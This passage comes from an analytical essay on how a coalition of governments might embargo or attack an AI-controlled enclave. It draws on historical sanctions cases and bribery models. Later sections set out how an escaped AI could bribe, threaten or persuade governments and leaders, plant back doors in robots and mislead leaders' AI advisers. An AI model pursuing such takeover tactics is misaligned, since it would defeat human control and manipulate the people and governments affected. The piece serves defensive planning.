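Tshombe could afford to do this because of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian-controlled mining company that produced 8 percent of the world's copper and 60 percent of its cobalt. The company advanced his new government about $25 million. In 1961 it was due to pay him some $52 million in dividends, export taxes and other fees, at least 80 percent of his budget, according to TIME's *Congo*. The company said Tshombe's government had forced it to hand over the money.

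The UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, thought the company did much more than reluctantly pay taxes. In *Letter Dated 15 December From Acting Secretary-General U Thant* (Thant, 1961), he told the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that local company officials had boasted of making bombs and armoured cars in the company's workshops. He added that some mercenaries carried papers describing them as company employees. The company's directors in Brussels denied helping in this way.

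No government recognised Katanga, but several helped it. Belgium supplied more than 200 officers and sergeants for its army and over a thousand technicians for its civil service. Portugal let weapons and mercenaries through from Angola, and the white-run federation to the south carried Katanga's copper on its railways. A London-dominated company owned 14.5 percent of Union Minière, the mining company, and TIME reported that many British members of Parliament who protested the UN's actions admitted to a personal financial interest. The United States wanted Katanga back in the Congo because it feared that a central government without the mining revenue would collapse and let the communists in.

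The Security Council had sent troops to the Congo in July 1960, but at first they had no mandate to end the secession. When they tried to expel the mercenaries in September 1961, Katangan forces captured a company of 155 Irish soldiers, and the UN had no way to counter a single Katangan jet. Thant's predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, died in a plane crash on his way to ceasefire talks. In December the UN came back with reinforcements that American aircraft had flown in. The fighting killed 206 Katangan and 21 UN soldiers, and Tshombe signed an agreement accepting the Congo's unity. After returning home, he declared that the agreement wasn't valid until Katanga's assembly had ratified it.

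Governments spent the next year discussing economic pressure. Belgium was reluctant from the start. When MacArthur, the American ambassador in Brussels, suggested making Belgian companies pay certain dividends directly to the Congolese government, Spaak said only that he was studying the matter (MacArthur, *Telegram From the Embassy in Belgium to the Department of State*, 1961). In January 1962, Spaak argued that pressure might make Tshombe abandon the agreement. American officials replied that Tshombe had signed only because he saw no acceptable alternative, and that any sign of Western disunity would encourage him to delay (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Belgium*, 1962).

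The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* summarises talks in London in May, where Britain said it would veto any UN resolution that might restart the fighting. A Belgian diplomat suggested stopping Katanga's exports by placing small UN units at two border points on the railways, though he admitted that he didn't much like the idea and that Spaak might not accept it. The Americans wanted to convince the mining companies that their position was in danger unless Katanga rejoined the Congo, but the joint paper left this out.

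In June 1962, Thant proposed that Belgium freeze the Congo's income in Brussels until the dispute ended, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*. That summer, Thant (1962) threatened to ask every UN member to ban Katangan copper and cobalt. The Spectator (1962) reported general agreement that the best sanction would be closing the railway that carried Katanga's copper to the Angolan coast. But the railway was largely British-owned, and the magazine predicted that the sanctions would lack international support.

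In December the Congo's prime minister finally asked 17 governments to stop importing the metals. According to Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament, Britain responded by welcoming Tshombe's offer to share his foreign earnings.

UN troops ended Katanga's secession by force within weeks. By then Belgium had changed its position, and Spaak publicly called Tshombe a rebel and said he would support military action. After Katangan soldiers fired on UN positions for four days, about 13,000 UN troops began an offensive on 28 December. UN fighter jets destroyed most of Katanga's small air force on the ground, and the last Katangan stronghold surrendered on 21 January 1963. Around ten UN soldiers died. The US and Soviet governments were both pleased with the outcome.

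The world therefore did remove a rich enclave that powerful companies wanted to keep, but it took two and a half years, and an embargo played almost no part. Governments found it easier to let a UN army attack Katanga than to stop buying its copper, because an embargo would have cost Belgian and British shareholders money, whereas Indian, Ethiopian, Irish and Swedish soldiers did much of the fighting.

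An AI-controlled enclave would be a harder case than Katanga. Katanga had a weak army, and the Congo's government wanted the province back. The mines would also remain whoever governed it, and Union Minière went on running them for nearly four years after the secession ended. If an enclave's exports depended on the AI, destroying the AI would end the supply for good, so the enclave's customers would have a stronger reason to protect it than Union Minière's shareholders had to protect Tshombe.

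### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1979

Governments imposed an embargo on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, but it leaked for 14 years. The colony's white minority government declared independence from Britain on 11 November 1965 to avoid rule by the black majority. Britain decided against using force and relied on sanctions.

Oil looked like the ideal target because Rhodesia produced none. According to Hansard, a British minister later told Parliament that losing imported fuel would gravely damage Rhodesia's economy and its ability to fight. Its crude oil arrived by ship at Beira, in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique, and went by pipeline to Rhodesia's only refinery. Britain banned oil sales on 17 December 1965. Hansard (1978) records that no oil entered Beira after that date and that the refinery received none after the end of the month. In January 1966, British prime minister Harold Wilson told other Commonwealth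 leaders that sanctions might end the rebellion in weeks rather than months.

The legal restrictions on trade with Rhodesia became stricter. In April 1966 the Security Council authorised Britain to use force if necessary to stop tankers taking oil to Beira for Rhodesia. That December it imposed the UN's first mandatory sanctions, and in May 1968 it extended them to nearly all trade.

The Royal Navy patrolled the waters off Beira for nine years. The operation involved 76 ships and cost more than £100 million, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2026). The navy intercepted 47 tankers and allowed 42 of them to proceed, according to Military Wiki's *Beira Patrol*. Mobley (2002), in *The Beira Patrol*, calls the blockade "ineffective and burdensome".

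The patrol kept the pipeline shut, as the Security Council had asked, but Rhodesia no longer needed it. Refined petrol and diesel came by road and rail from South Africa, and through Lourenço Marques, another Mozambican port, which the resolution didn't cover. Rhodesia used only a few hundred thousand tonnes of oil a year, so its suppliers could easily hide that among South Africa's much larger imports.

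Western oil companies supplied much of Rhodesia's oil. David Owen, who became Britain's foreign secretary in 1977, described one arrangement in The Insider, a Zimbabwean publication. Shell and BP stopped delivering oil to Rhodesia, the French company Total delivered it instead, and Shell and BP gave Total an equal amount in South Africa. This swap lasted until 1971. The companies told the British government, BP's largest shareholder, about the swap in 1968, but the government took no steps to prosecute them.

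Shell and BP were not the only oil companies supplying Rhodesia. *1978 Statement on Rhodesia* (Owen, 1978) said that Total and the American companies Caltex and Mobil appeared not to have been influenced by their governments at all. Mobil's South African subsidiary disguised its sales through a chain of intermediary companies, which it called a "paper-chase". In 1978 an official inquiry under the lawyer Thomas Bingham exposed the British companies' part in the trade. *1978 Speech on Rhodesia* (Wilson, 1978), given after Wilson had left office, cited a newspaper report that one of the British companies had still been supplying Rhodesia four days before the inquiry's findings appeared.

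Britain could have tried to close the main route by threatening South Africa with sanctions too. But it had large investments there, as Owen reminded Parliament, and it hoped that South Africa would restrain the Rhodesians. In 1971, after lobbying by American metal companies, the U.S. Congress allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome, partly because the main alternative supplier was the Soviet Union. It did not end this exemption until 1977. Governments might well make a similar argument about an enclave if refusing its chips meant buying more from a rival.

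The embargo cut Rhodesia's exports by more than a third in 1966 and badly hurt its tobacco farmers. But the economy then grew for years, as the country made more goods at home and paid middlemen to handle its trade.

Sanctions on Rhodesia placed one of the heaviest burdens on Zambia, a neighbour that supported them. Landlocked Zambia had relied on Rhodesia for coal, fuel and the railway that carried its copper. A speaker in SAIIA's *Zambia* (1968) predicted that sanctions would keep damaging Zambia's economy and that Zambians would blame Britain for leaving them to "bear the brunt". Britain, Canada and the United States flew in fuel for a time, and China later paid for a railway to the Tanzanian coast, which was not finished until 1975.

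After Mozambique became independent in 1975 and closed its border with Rhodesia in March 1976, almost all of Rhodesia's trade had to pass through South Africa. South Africa held up some supplies that year, and in September the Rhodesian leader, Ian Smith, accepted the principle of majority rule. The war continued until a settlement in December 1979. Guerrilla attacks were also growing, so sanctions don't fully explain the outcome, but Rhodesia became much easier to pressure once a single neighbour controlled its supplies. A coalition might therefore achieve more by winning over an enclave's last important supplier than by recruiting another 50 states that sell it nothing.

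### When evasion pays

A company that cares only about money will keep trading with the enclave as long as the profit is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a shipment earns 150, the penalty is 300 and the chance of being caught is 30 percent. The average penalty is then 90, so the company gains 60 per shipment on average. To stop it, the coalition would have to raise the chance of being caught above 50 percent or the penalty above 500. Seizing the profit from intercepted shipments, on top of the existing penalty, would not be enough, because the average profit would fall only to 105, which is still more than 90.

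A successful embargo also makes evasion more profitable. If scarcity doubles the profit to 300, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 at the same odds of being caught. A coalition that persuaded nine of ten suppliers to stop would need to watch the tenth much more closely.

"Caught" in this calculation has to mean caught and punished. Nobody prosecuted Shell or BP over Rhodesia, even after the Bingham inquiry, so the effective penalty was zero, whatever the statute allowed.

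The damage from a sale can also far exceed the profit. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale was worth about $17 million, and American officials thought that restoring the US Navy's lost advantage would cost billions. An enclave that lacked one machine could afford to pay many times the normal price for it. Its exports would be even easier to smuggle, since a reseller could offer the enclave's software under another name and many customers wouldn't know where it came from.

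Governments often let their companies evade sanctions, even those imposed by a friendly state. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), a study of American sanctions from 1950 onwards, the political scientist Bryan Early found that they were much less likely to work when other countries supported the target. Some countries gave aid, usually for political reasons and at a loss, as the Soviet Union did to Cuba. Others traded with the target, mostly because their companies could profit, as Dubai did with Iran.

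In Early's cases, American allies were more likely than other states to undermine sanctions through trade. They tended to have large, open economies, and they could reasonably expect Washington to value the alliance more than the embargo. A coalition against an enclave should therefore not assume that its closest partners will be its most reliable ones. But most of these cases involved countries that did not threaten anyone's survival. An ally that believed the enclave might destroy it would have a reason to restrain its companies that it did not have in the case of Cuba.

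### When sanctions coalitions hold

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which analysed about a hundred cases of economic sanctions, gives some idea of how to keep coalition partners committed. Other states cooperated more when an international organisation had called for the sanctions. They also cooperated more when the leading state accepted substantial costs itself, because this showed that it was serious and wouldn't quietly resume trading. Britain's conduct over Rhodesia fits this last finding fairly well. Britain asked other states to give up trade while it protected its own business in South Africa, and few of them tried very hard to comply.

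In a 2000 article, Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, used the same kind of data to examine why sanctions that many states had joined seemed to succeed less often than those with few participants. He concluded that cooperation usually broke down after governments had agreed to it, when exporters complained, one member began to cheat and the others followed. Coalitions backed by an international organisation held together better, because governments could resist pressure at home by pointing to a shared obligation, and the organisation could help monitor and compensate members.

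The embargo on Rhodesia leaked even though it had the strongest legal support the UN could give. Portugal and South Africa openly rejected it, and the UN had no means of inspecting what crossed their borders.

These studies also measure success by whether the target conceded. A coalition trying to cut off an enclave's supply of parts would not need the AI to concede, so a low success rate for sanctions in general is fairly weak evidence about the coalition's chances. The findings on cheating are more useful, because a single machine that reaches the enclave does the same harm whatever the embargo is meant to achieve.

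### China's rare-earth controls

A 2025 dispute over rare earths showed how quickly a supplier can exploit dependence. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Several countries mine them, but China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. The United States spent only about $170 million on imported rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Deliveries slowed sharply, and in May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for about a week. The United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software and some other products to China. It lifted those restrictions in early July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies.

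In October, China added five more metals and announced a rule that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the products' value. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export rule aimed at subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The April licensing requirements remained in force.

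The largest economy in the world therefore made concessions over a trade that was tiny by its standards. Governments might weigh an embargo the same way if an enclave were the only source of a vital drug or industrial part, since the total value of the trade would be a poor measure of the harm from losing it. China's position also refines Farrell and Newman's point about commodities. The ore is fairly common, but refining has become a chokepoint because China did it so cheaply that competitors closed. An AI with efficient factories could create similar chokepoints in many industries, whether or not it sought political influence.

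The comparison is limited because Washington was in a dispute over tariffs and had relatively little to lose by backing down. It might have accepted closed car plants if it had thought its survival was at stake. A long trade war would also have hurt China badly, which gave it a reason to settle that a self-sufficient enclave would not have.

### Making the break cheaper

Governments could reduce their dependence on the enclave before they had to decide whether to join a blockade. Stockpiles would give them time. If a country holds six months' supply of a drug and another manufacturer needs 18 months to start making it, patients still face a year without it, but the government doesn't have to give in during the first week. Online services can't be stockpiled, but governments could keep other AI systems available and retain enough trained staff to run hospitals and power grids without the enclave,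 even if less well.

Substitute suppliers last longer but are expensive to keep in business. When China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan responded by building up stocks, using less and financing an Australian mining company. These measures cut China's share of Japan's supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but that took a decade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department put $400 million into the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price of nearly twice the market rate. Without such a guarantee, an efficient competitor could bankrupt a new supplier by cutting prices, and an enclave could probably do this to almost any supplier.

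Compensation could bring in states that would otherwise lose too much by joining. The trading partner in the earlier example stays out because it would lose 400 by acting, against an expected loss of 200 if nobody acts. Suppose that two distant states, which would each lose only 50 by acting, pay it 125 each. Its loss from acting falls from 400 to 150, which is 50 less than it expects to lose if nobody acts, so it joins. Each distant state gives up 175 in total, which is still 25 less than its own expected loss if nobody acts.

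Getting distant states to compensate the enclave's trading partner, and to keep paying, would be difficult. Each would rather others paid, and the trading partner would have reason to exaggerate its losses. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state hurt by sanctions only the right to consult the Security Council. When the UN imposed an embargo on Iraq in 1990, wealthy governments pledged billions of dollars to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which had lost trade, pipeline fees and remittances. But those governments were urgently organising a war. An embargo on a quiet enclave might last for years, and a trading partner would want the money guaranteed before it let its old suppliers go out of business again or turned away the enclave's ships.

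## Bribes, separate deals and the splitting of a coalition

A coalition can pay a hesitant state to join, but the enclave can pay the same state to stay out. The enclave's task is also simpler, because its opponents need ships, airbases and customs officers working together for months or years, while the enclave only needs enough governments to do nothing.

### Shulman's bargaining argument

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman said that an AI that had escaped human control might first seek out the governments with the most to gain from a deal. If the United States and its allies led in AI, it could approach a shunned state such as North Korea, or a great power that had fallen behind, such as China or Russia. It would ask for help building robots and server farms that it controlled. In return, it would offer technology to help the country catch up, which Shulman thought might be worth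 as much as the planet.

The AI could add that refusing would achieve nothing, because the leading powers would stay ahead or some other government would accept. It could also threaten governments that refused and offer to spare those that cooperated. Shulman suggested it might threaten individual leaders as well as whole countries.

He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors had better weapons and could win local battles, but were far too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone. Peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them and did most of the fighting. Afterwards the Spanish gradually subjugated their allies too. Patel added the example of the East India Company, which sided with some Indian kingdoms against others as it spread across the subcontinent.

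Patel wondered what government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China and Russia would refuse, and found it easier to imagine the AI posing as a criminal gang that needed servers. "One might hope that," Shulman replied, but he thought governments would hear plenty of arguments for accepting the AI's offer. The AI could say that it wasn't hostile and that treating its partners well later would require little of it, which Shulman considered "not totally unbelievable". A government would also have to consider what would happen if it refused and a rival accepted.

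The conquest of Mexico is good evidence that people will side with a dangerous newcomer against an enemy they know. It is weaker evidence about modern governments, because Tlaxcala, Spain's most important ally, had fought the Aztecs for decades and knew almost nothing about Spain, while a government today would know how the conquest ended. Still, a government that expected the enclave to turn on it could take the bribe anyway if it believed that its own refusal would change nothing.

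### A bribe that costs almost nothing

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004; final version 2007) shows how an outsider can exploit that belief.

Suppose five states vote on whether to attack the enclave, and three votes are enough to authorise it. Each state values the attack at 10, after subtracting its own costs. The enclave offers to pay each state 11 for a no vote that is pivotal and 0.1 for a no vote that is not.

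| Other states voting yes | Value of voting yes | Value of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (no attack either way) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 (this state decides) | 10 | 11 |
| 3 or 4 (attack either way) | 10 | 10.1 |

Voting no is better in every row, so all five states vote no. No state could have changed the result alone, so the enclave owes each only 0.1. It has prevented an attack worth 50 to the five states together for a total of 0.5.

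The states have to believe that the enclave will pay. If three voted no and two voted yes, each of the three no votes would be pivotal and the enclave would owe 33. It therefore has to look able to pay 33, even though it expects to pay almost nothing. It also has to see how each state voted. The states must care only about whether the attack happens, and must decide separately. Even if they talk to each other, a state that had promised to vote yes would still do better by voting no.

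Binding pledges would help. If each state deposited 20 beforehand and lost it by voting no, the enclave's least expensive option would be to pay four states a little over 20 each, or about 80 in total. With four no votes, no single state could change the result by switching its vote, so each bribe would only have to cover the lost deposit. With only three, the bribes would also have to make up for the lost attack, which would cost about 90 in total. Anger at home could work like a deposit if voters would punish a government for siding with the enclave.

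Secret votes would also make bribery more expensive, because the enclave could no longer reward a pivotal vote. It could only promise to pay if there was no attack, and it would have to offer three states a little more than 10 each. The total, just over 30, is still well below the 50 that an attack would be worth to the enclave's opponents. Secrecy is also hard to arrange, since everyone can see which states have joined an embargo or lent an airbase. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless voters put strong and well-informed pressure on their representatives, in which case an open vote is better.

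The cost of bribery depends on the voting rule. If any one of the five states could launch the attack alone, every refusal would be pivotal, so the enclave would have to pay all five in full, a total of 55. If the attack needed all five, one refusal would block it, and the enclave could again get its way for 0.5. Bribery is therefore an expensive defence against a strike that several states could each carry out, but potentially a very cheap one against an embargo that needs every supplier.

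A coalition could guard against bribes by agreeing that an operation will go ahead unless every member votes to cancel it. According to Dal Bó, no one can bribe a committee at no cost if its members can switch to such a rule, by secret vote, after hearing the offers. But the rule would let the most aggressive member drag the others into a war.

Real governments would not calculate this neatly, and they rarely settle such a matter in one vote. But the offer is simple enough for an ambassador to make in private. A government would receive a small favour for staying out of the coalition, and a very large one if staying out turned out to have saved the enclave.

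### Exclusive contracts

*Naked Exclusion*, a 1991 article by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, describes how customers can fall into a similar trap without any vote. A dominant seller pays its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. A rival will build a factory only if enough customers remain free to buy from it. A customer that expects most of the others to sign may as well sign too for a small payment, and then they all keep paying the dominant seller's price.

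Suppose ten countries buy a drug from the enclave, and each would gain 10 if a second manufacturer entered the market. The manufacturer needs at least four of them as customers, so the enclave can keep it out by signing exclusive contracts with seven. A country that expects the other nine to sign gains nothing by holding out. If it expects them to refuse, it should refuse too, since 10 is worth far more than the enclave's token payment. These countries could therefore escape by trusting one another to refuse, but the five voting states could not escape that way.

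The economist Ilya Segal generalised this kind of argument in 1999, and Dal Bó describes his model as consistent with Segal's. In 2000 Segal and Michael Whinston showed that a seller can do even better by approaching customers one at a time. In the example, the first country knows that if it refuses, the enclave can still get seven signatures from the other nine, so it signs for a token sum. The next six do the same. Shulman's AI makes a similar point when it tells a government that somebody else will accept.

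An enclave could use exclusive contracts to stop other suppliers from replacing it, which would deepen the dependence that makes an embargo painful. It could also pay a neighbour to promise not to host foreign aircraft. Governments could protect themselves by agreeing early not to sign exclusive contracts with the enclave, and by making such contracts unenforceable in their courts.

### Aid for members of the Security Council

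Governments seem to pay for influence over votes. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the aid that developing countries received before, during and after their two-year terms on the Council. American aid rose by 59 percent when a country joined, and UN aid rose by 8 percent.

American aid to a country rose in the year it was elected to the Security Council, stayed high during its term and then returned to roughly its old level. The increase was nearly 170 percent in the years when the Council was most in the news, while aid hardly changed in the quietest years. Countries campaign for a seat years ahead, so they could not have known which years would be eventful. This timing makes it unlikely that members received more aid because membership drew attention to their needs, or because they won a seat just as they were becoming more important.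 The study measures aid to members, though, and does not establish that the money changed anyone's vote.

The sums were small. The average country in the data received about $26 million a year from the United States, in 1996 dollars, so 59 percent more would be about $16 million. At that price, an enclave could reward seven elected members, enough to block a resolution, for around $110 million a year in total. A vote on an enclave would surely cost more than an ordinary one, especially if other governments were also bidding, but the enclave might need only one permanent member's veto.

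### The coalition against Iraq, 1990 to 1991

Paying for military help is also common. Henke (2019) examined seven multinational operations since the Second World War and found payments in all of them. Some covered the direct costs of sending troops, such as transport and equipment. Others were unrelated to those costs, such as debt relief, trade agreements or weapons. Both sides usually prefer to keep such deals quiet, so the record is incomplete.

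The most useful case is the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, because Iraq tried to buy off its opponents while the United States was paying them. Besides the Americans, 29 states sent ground troops. Washington particularly wanted Arab and Muslim members, because many Arabs would otherwise have seen the operation as a return of Western colonialism.

Egypt sent 33,600 soldiers. In return, the United States cancelled $7.1 billion of Egyptian military debt and later persuaded other creditors to forgive half of the $20 billion that Egypt owed them. Syria received about $2.2 billion, and the United States eased its sanctions on the country. Turkey, whose cooperation was needed to stop Iraqi oil exports through its territory, was offered $8.3 billion in aid, $8 billion in military equipment and free oil. Even Jordan, where openly siding with the Americans might have caused an uprising, received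 about $1 billion for what Henke calls "implicit cooperation".

Part of this was compensation. MERIP's *Economic Impact of the Crisis in Egypt* (1991) cites a World Bank estimate that the crisis cost Egypt $3.6 billion in foreign exchange, mainly because its workers came home from the Gulf and tourists stayed away. But the debt relief alone was worth much more than that, so Egypt probably gained overall.

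The Security Council authorised force on 29 November 1990 by 12 votes to 2, according to a list from the US Department of Defense. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The next day, China's foreign minister met President Bush at the White House, ending much of the isolation that had followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

An American official said Yemen's November vote would be the most expensive it ever cast, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen. Paul (1991), in *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution*, interviewed Yemen's ambassador, Abdallah al-Ashtal, a month later. Al-Ashtal described "all kinds of pressures and inducements" and noted that Ethiopia's poor relations with Washington had suddenly improved. Yemen's heaviest loss came from Saudi Arabia, which had made about 900,000 Yemeni workers leave. Most had left before the vote, so the Saudis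 were punishing Yemen's general stance, which al-Ashtal insisted was neutral.

Iraq made its own offers. In August it gave back Iranian land it had held since the Iran-Iraq War, and in September it promised free oil to poor countries. It released foreign hostages to visiting politicians a few at a time. When the coalition began bombing, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, hoping that Israeli retaliation would drive Arab states out of the coalition.

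None of this broke the coalition. The offer of free oil was nearly worthless while the embargo prevented Iraq from delivering any. Iran took back its land and still demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Iraqi pilots flew more than a hundred aircraft to Iran during the war to save them from the bombing, and Iran kept them.

Like Iraq, an enclave that depended on ships could offer little once a coalition had closed its ports, but one that could send designs, software or money through a cable could keep bribing governments during a blockade.

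States can also exploit a coalition's generosity. Henke describes "opportunistic" states that treat an operation as a chance to bargain. During the Korean War, South Africa threatened to withdraw its forces unless the United States sold it new jets, and it bought them for $5,447 each instead of the usual $58,000. In a confrontation with an AI-controlled enclave, such a state could take offers from both the coalition and the enclave.

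### Turkey's refusal in 2003

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States wanted to send 62,000 troops to Turkey to open a northern front. *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Migdalovitz, 2003), describes an American offer of $6 billion in aid, part of which could have supported $24 billion in loan guarantees. Turkey would also have received trade benefits.

On 1 March, 264 members of the Turkish parliament voted for the deployment and 250 against. Because 19 abstained, the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. Ninety-nine members of the governing party voted against it. Many feared that the war would create an independent Kurdish state in Iraq, and Turkey's ambassador in Washington put public opposition to the war at 95 percent.

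The Americans had told Turkey that they would go to war with or without its bases, according to MERIP's *Turkey's Dangerous Game* (2003). If so, refusing could not prevent the war and would only lose Turkey the money. General Hilmi Özkök, the head of the armed forces, said publicly, but only after the vote, that Turkey would suffer the same damage whether or not it took part, and would receive compensation only if it did.

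Turkish leaders may not have believed the American threat. The Washington Institute argues that the governing party overestimated its influence, partly because the United States kept extending its deadlines. When the invasion began without a northern front, Turkey opened its airspace. The United States gave it a smaller package of $1 billion, which it could use to borrow $8.5 billion.

The vote is a good reason to doubt that money will always work. Legislators cared more about not being seen to support a war their voters hated than about an offer that was large for Turkey's economy. A bribe from an enclave might be even less popular than one from an ally, so the AI would probably have more success with governments that could hide the payment or didn't need a parliament's approval.

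### Safe passage in the Red Sea

The Houthis spent much less to divide their opponents. At first they attacked ships they said had links to Israel. After the United States and Britain began bombing them, the Houthis began targeting American and British ships too. They also told China and Russia that those countries' ships could pass safely.

Captains soon began broadcasting messages such as "all Chinese crew" in the signals that identify their ships. The exemption was not fully reliable, since a Houthi missile hit a Chinese-owned tanker, the Huang Pu, in March 2024. But the exemption gave China another reason to leave the fighting to others. UN investigators later reported that some shipping agents were paying the Houthis for safe passage. They cited an estimate of $180 million a month but could not verify it.

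Neighbours stayed out as well. Saudi Arabia, which had spent years fighting the Houthis, did not want to lose its truce with them. Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell by about 60 percent in 2024, yet it did not join the American-led naval operation. Bahrain was the only Arab state that joined openly. The European Union ran its own mission, which protected ships but did not attack targets in Yemen.

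In March 2025 the United States began a much heavier bombing campaign against the Houthis. Within two months it had reportedly spent more than $1 billion and lost several drones and two fighter jets. On 6 May, Oman announced that the Americans and the Houthis had agreed to stop attacking each other. The Houthis said the deal did not cover Israel and kept firing missiles at it. In July they sank two Greek-operated cargo ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, killing several sailors, but the United States did not resume its bombing.

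The Houthis had only to stop attacking one country's ships to get this separate deal. That country was the coalition's largest member. The largest member usually contributes the most, so it has the most to gain from leaving, and the others may be unable to continue without it. An enclave could likewise offer its first ceasefire to the strongest state attacking it.

The United States could make a separate deal with the Houthis fairly safely because they did not threaten its survival. A government that made a similar deal with a growing enclave might have to fight it later under worse conditions. The government might still sign if it faced immediate losses and thought the later danger unlikely.

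### Would a bribed state have to trust the enclave?

Patel's doubt is essentially that a state that accepts a bribe may have to live beside an enclave that soon no longer needs its help. This doubt is strongest when the state is pivotal.

The distant state in the earlier example expects to lose 200 if the enclave survives and 50 if the state helps destroy it. If the state's choice decides the outcome, a bribe has to be worth more than 150 to change that choice. If the disaster, which the state considers 20 percent likely, would also wipe out the bribe, the bribe has to be worth more than about 188.

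But if the attack will succeed or fail regardless of what this state does, the state gains from even a tiny bribe and also saves the 50. It does not have to trust the enclave, because it faces the same danger whether or not it takes the money. A government could therefore accept a bribe without being stupid in Patel's sense, although a group of governments that all reasoned this way would be making a terrible mistake.

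Distrust would do more damage to the scheme in Dal Bó's model. The enclave promises 11 to a state whose no vote is pivotal, but the payment comes due only after that vote has saved the enclave, when it has little reason to pay. If nobody believed the promise, each state would expect only 0.1 for voting no. Three states could then vote yes while the other two took their 0.1. None of the three would want to switch, since it would give up 10 to gain 0.1. All five could also still vote no, because a single yes vote would change nothing. Distrust therefore makes an attack possible, but the states still need some way to settle which three will support it.

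The enclave could try to restore confidence by depositing 33 with a neutral bank. If all went well, it would get almost all of the money back. But it would need a bank that every government trusted and that the coalition couldn't force to freeze the account.

Payment in advance works best when a government can check what it has received and keep it without the enclave's help. Cash is the simplest example, and a drug formula that the country's own laboratories can test might be nearly as good. Shulman made a similar suggestion to Patel. He acknowledged the "trust issues" but thought an AI could hand over things with "verifiable immediate benefits".

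The enclave would then have to trust the government, which might keep the payment and join the attack anyway, much as Iran kept Iraq's concessions. Small, repeated exchanges reduce the risk for both sides. A smuggler paid for each machine on delivery never has to trust the enclave for more than one shipment. Bribes should therefore be especially effective for getting goods through an embargo.

Bribes should be less effective at buying long-term protection or military support, because no payment today can guarantee how the enclave will treat its partner once the enclave is much stronger. Any settlement with the enclave would have the same problem. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some tax privileges for generations after the conquest of Mexico. But Spain still needed its people as soldiers and settlers, whereas a self-sufficient enclave would not need its partner's people.

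Some advance payments could also be traps. Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes post that AIs might help people manufacture robots with hidden back doors, which would let the AIs take control later. A government that accepted robots or software from an enclave would be in more danger than one that accepted gold, and it would need experts who could tell whether they were safe.

The person who takes a bribe does not always bear the consequences. A president who expects to lose power next year might accept money or protection now and leave a successor to handle the enclave. Distrust between the enclave and the country as a whole would then matter much less.

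### What a coalition could offer instead

A coalition can use Dal Bó's scheme against the enclave. Suppose the coalition's leader promises 2 to any state whose yes vote is pivotal and 0.2 to any other state that votes yes, while the enclave's original offer still stands. A pivotal state now gets 12 by voting yes and 11 by voting no. In every other case, a state gets 0.1 more by voting yes. All five vote yes, and the leader pays them 0.2 each, a total of 1.

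The enclave could then raise its offer. Dal Bó points out that a briber can no longer succeed at no cost when a rival is also bidding, although it still may if entering the contest costs the rival something. Much would depend on how much each side could pay and whose promises governments believed.

A young enclave would probably be outbid if it tried to buy governments' support. In 1990 and 1991 the United States collected more than $54 billion from other governments for the war against Iraq, and passed more than $16 billion of it on to coalition members. An enclave could hardly match that with stolen money, and any money it spent on bribes would leave less for its factories.

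The enclave might do better by offering technology that nobody else could supply. The coalition's best answer would be to share its own AI systems with states that had fallen behind, preferably before the enclave approached them. The leading powers might be reluctant to share, as Washington was even with testers from Britain, its ally.

Democracies can also be slow to deliver what their leaders promise. In September 1990 a congressional committee shelved President Bush's request to cancel Egypt's military debt, according to a chronology from the Institute for Palestine Studies. Congress agreed later, but an AI could pay without any legislature's approval. Unlike a self-sufficient enclave, though, the coalition's members will probably still need one another in ten years, which gives them a reason to keep their promises.

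Paying members over the life of the operation would be safer than paying them at the start, since a member that already had the money might make its own deal with the enclave. The leading state also needs a reason to stay. In 1991 Germany, Japan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and others covered most of the extra cost of the war to the United States, so Washington had little financial reason to stop early. Nobody covered its costs in this way in the Red Sea. In March 2025, in a group chat that an American magazine published, Vice President J.D. Vance complained that 40 percent of Europe's trade went through the Suez Canal and only 3 percent of America's did. The United States made its separate deal less than two months later.

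## Persuading publics and governments

Persuasion could make a government, or the voters it answers to, want to tolerate the enclave, whereas a bribe pays a government to tolerate an enclave it dislikes. An AI could put its case to millions of people at little extra cost. Its audiences would be voters, leaders and their staff, and the AI systems that advise those leaders.

The enclave would want voters to believe it was harmless and useful. It might add that its AIs had rights, and that the governments calling for war really wanted its technology. Leaders would probably hear more practical arguments, for example that a strike would fail or that their allies were about to make separate deals. The leaders' AI advisers might come across planted evidence, or arguments that helping to destroy another AI is wrong.

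The enclave could often delay action against it by making people want to wait, without winning them over. It may also be easier for an AI to create doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI talked to people about issues such as housing and immigration. When researchers told it to reduce people's confidence in their own views, it did, and the effect lasted up to 21 days, but it could not increase their confidence.

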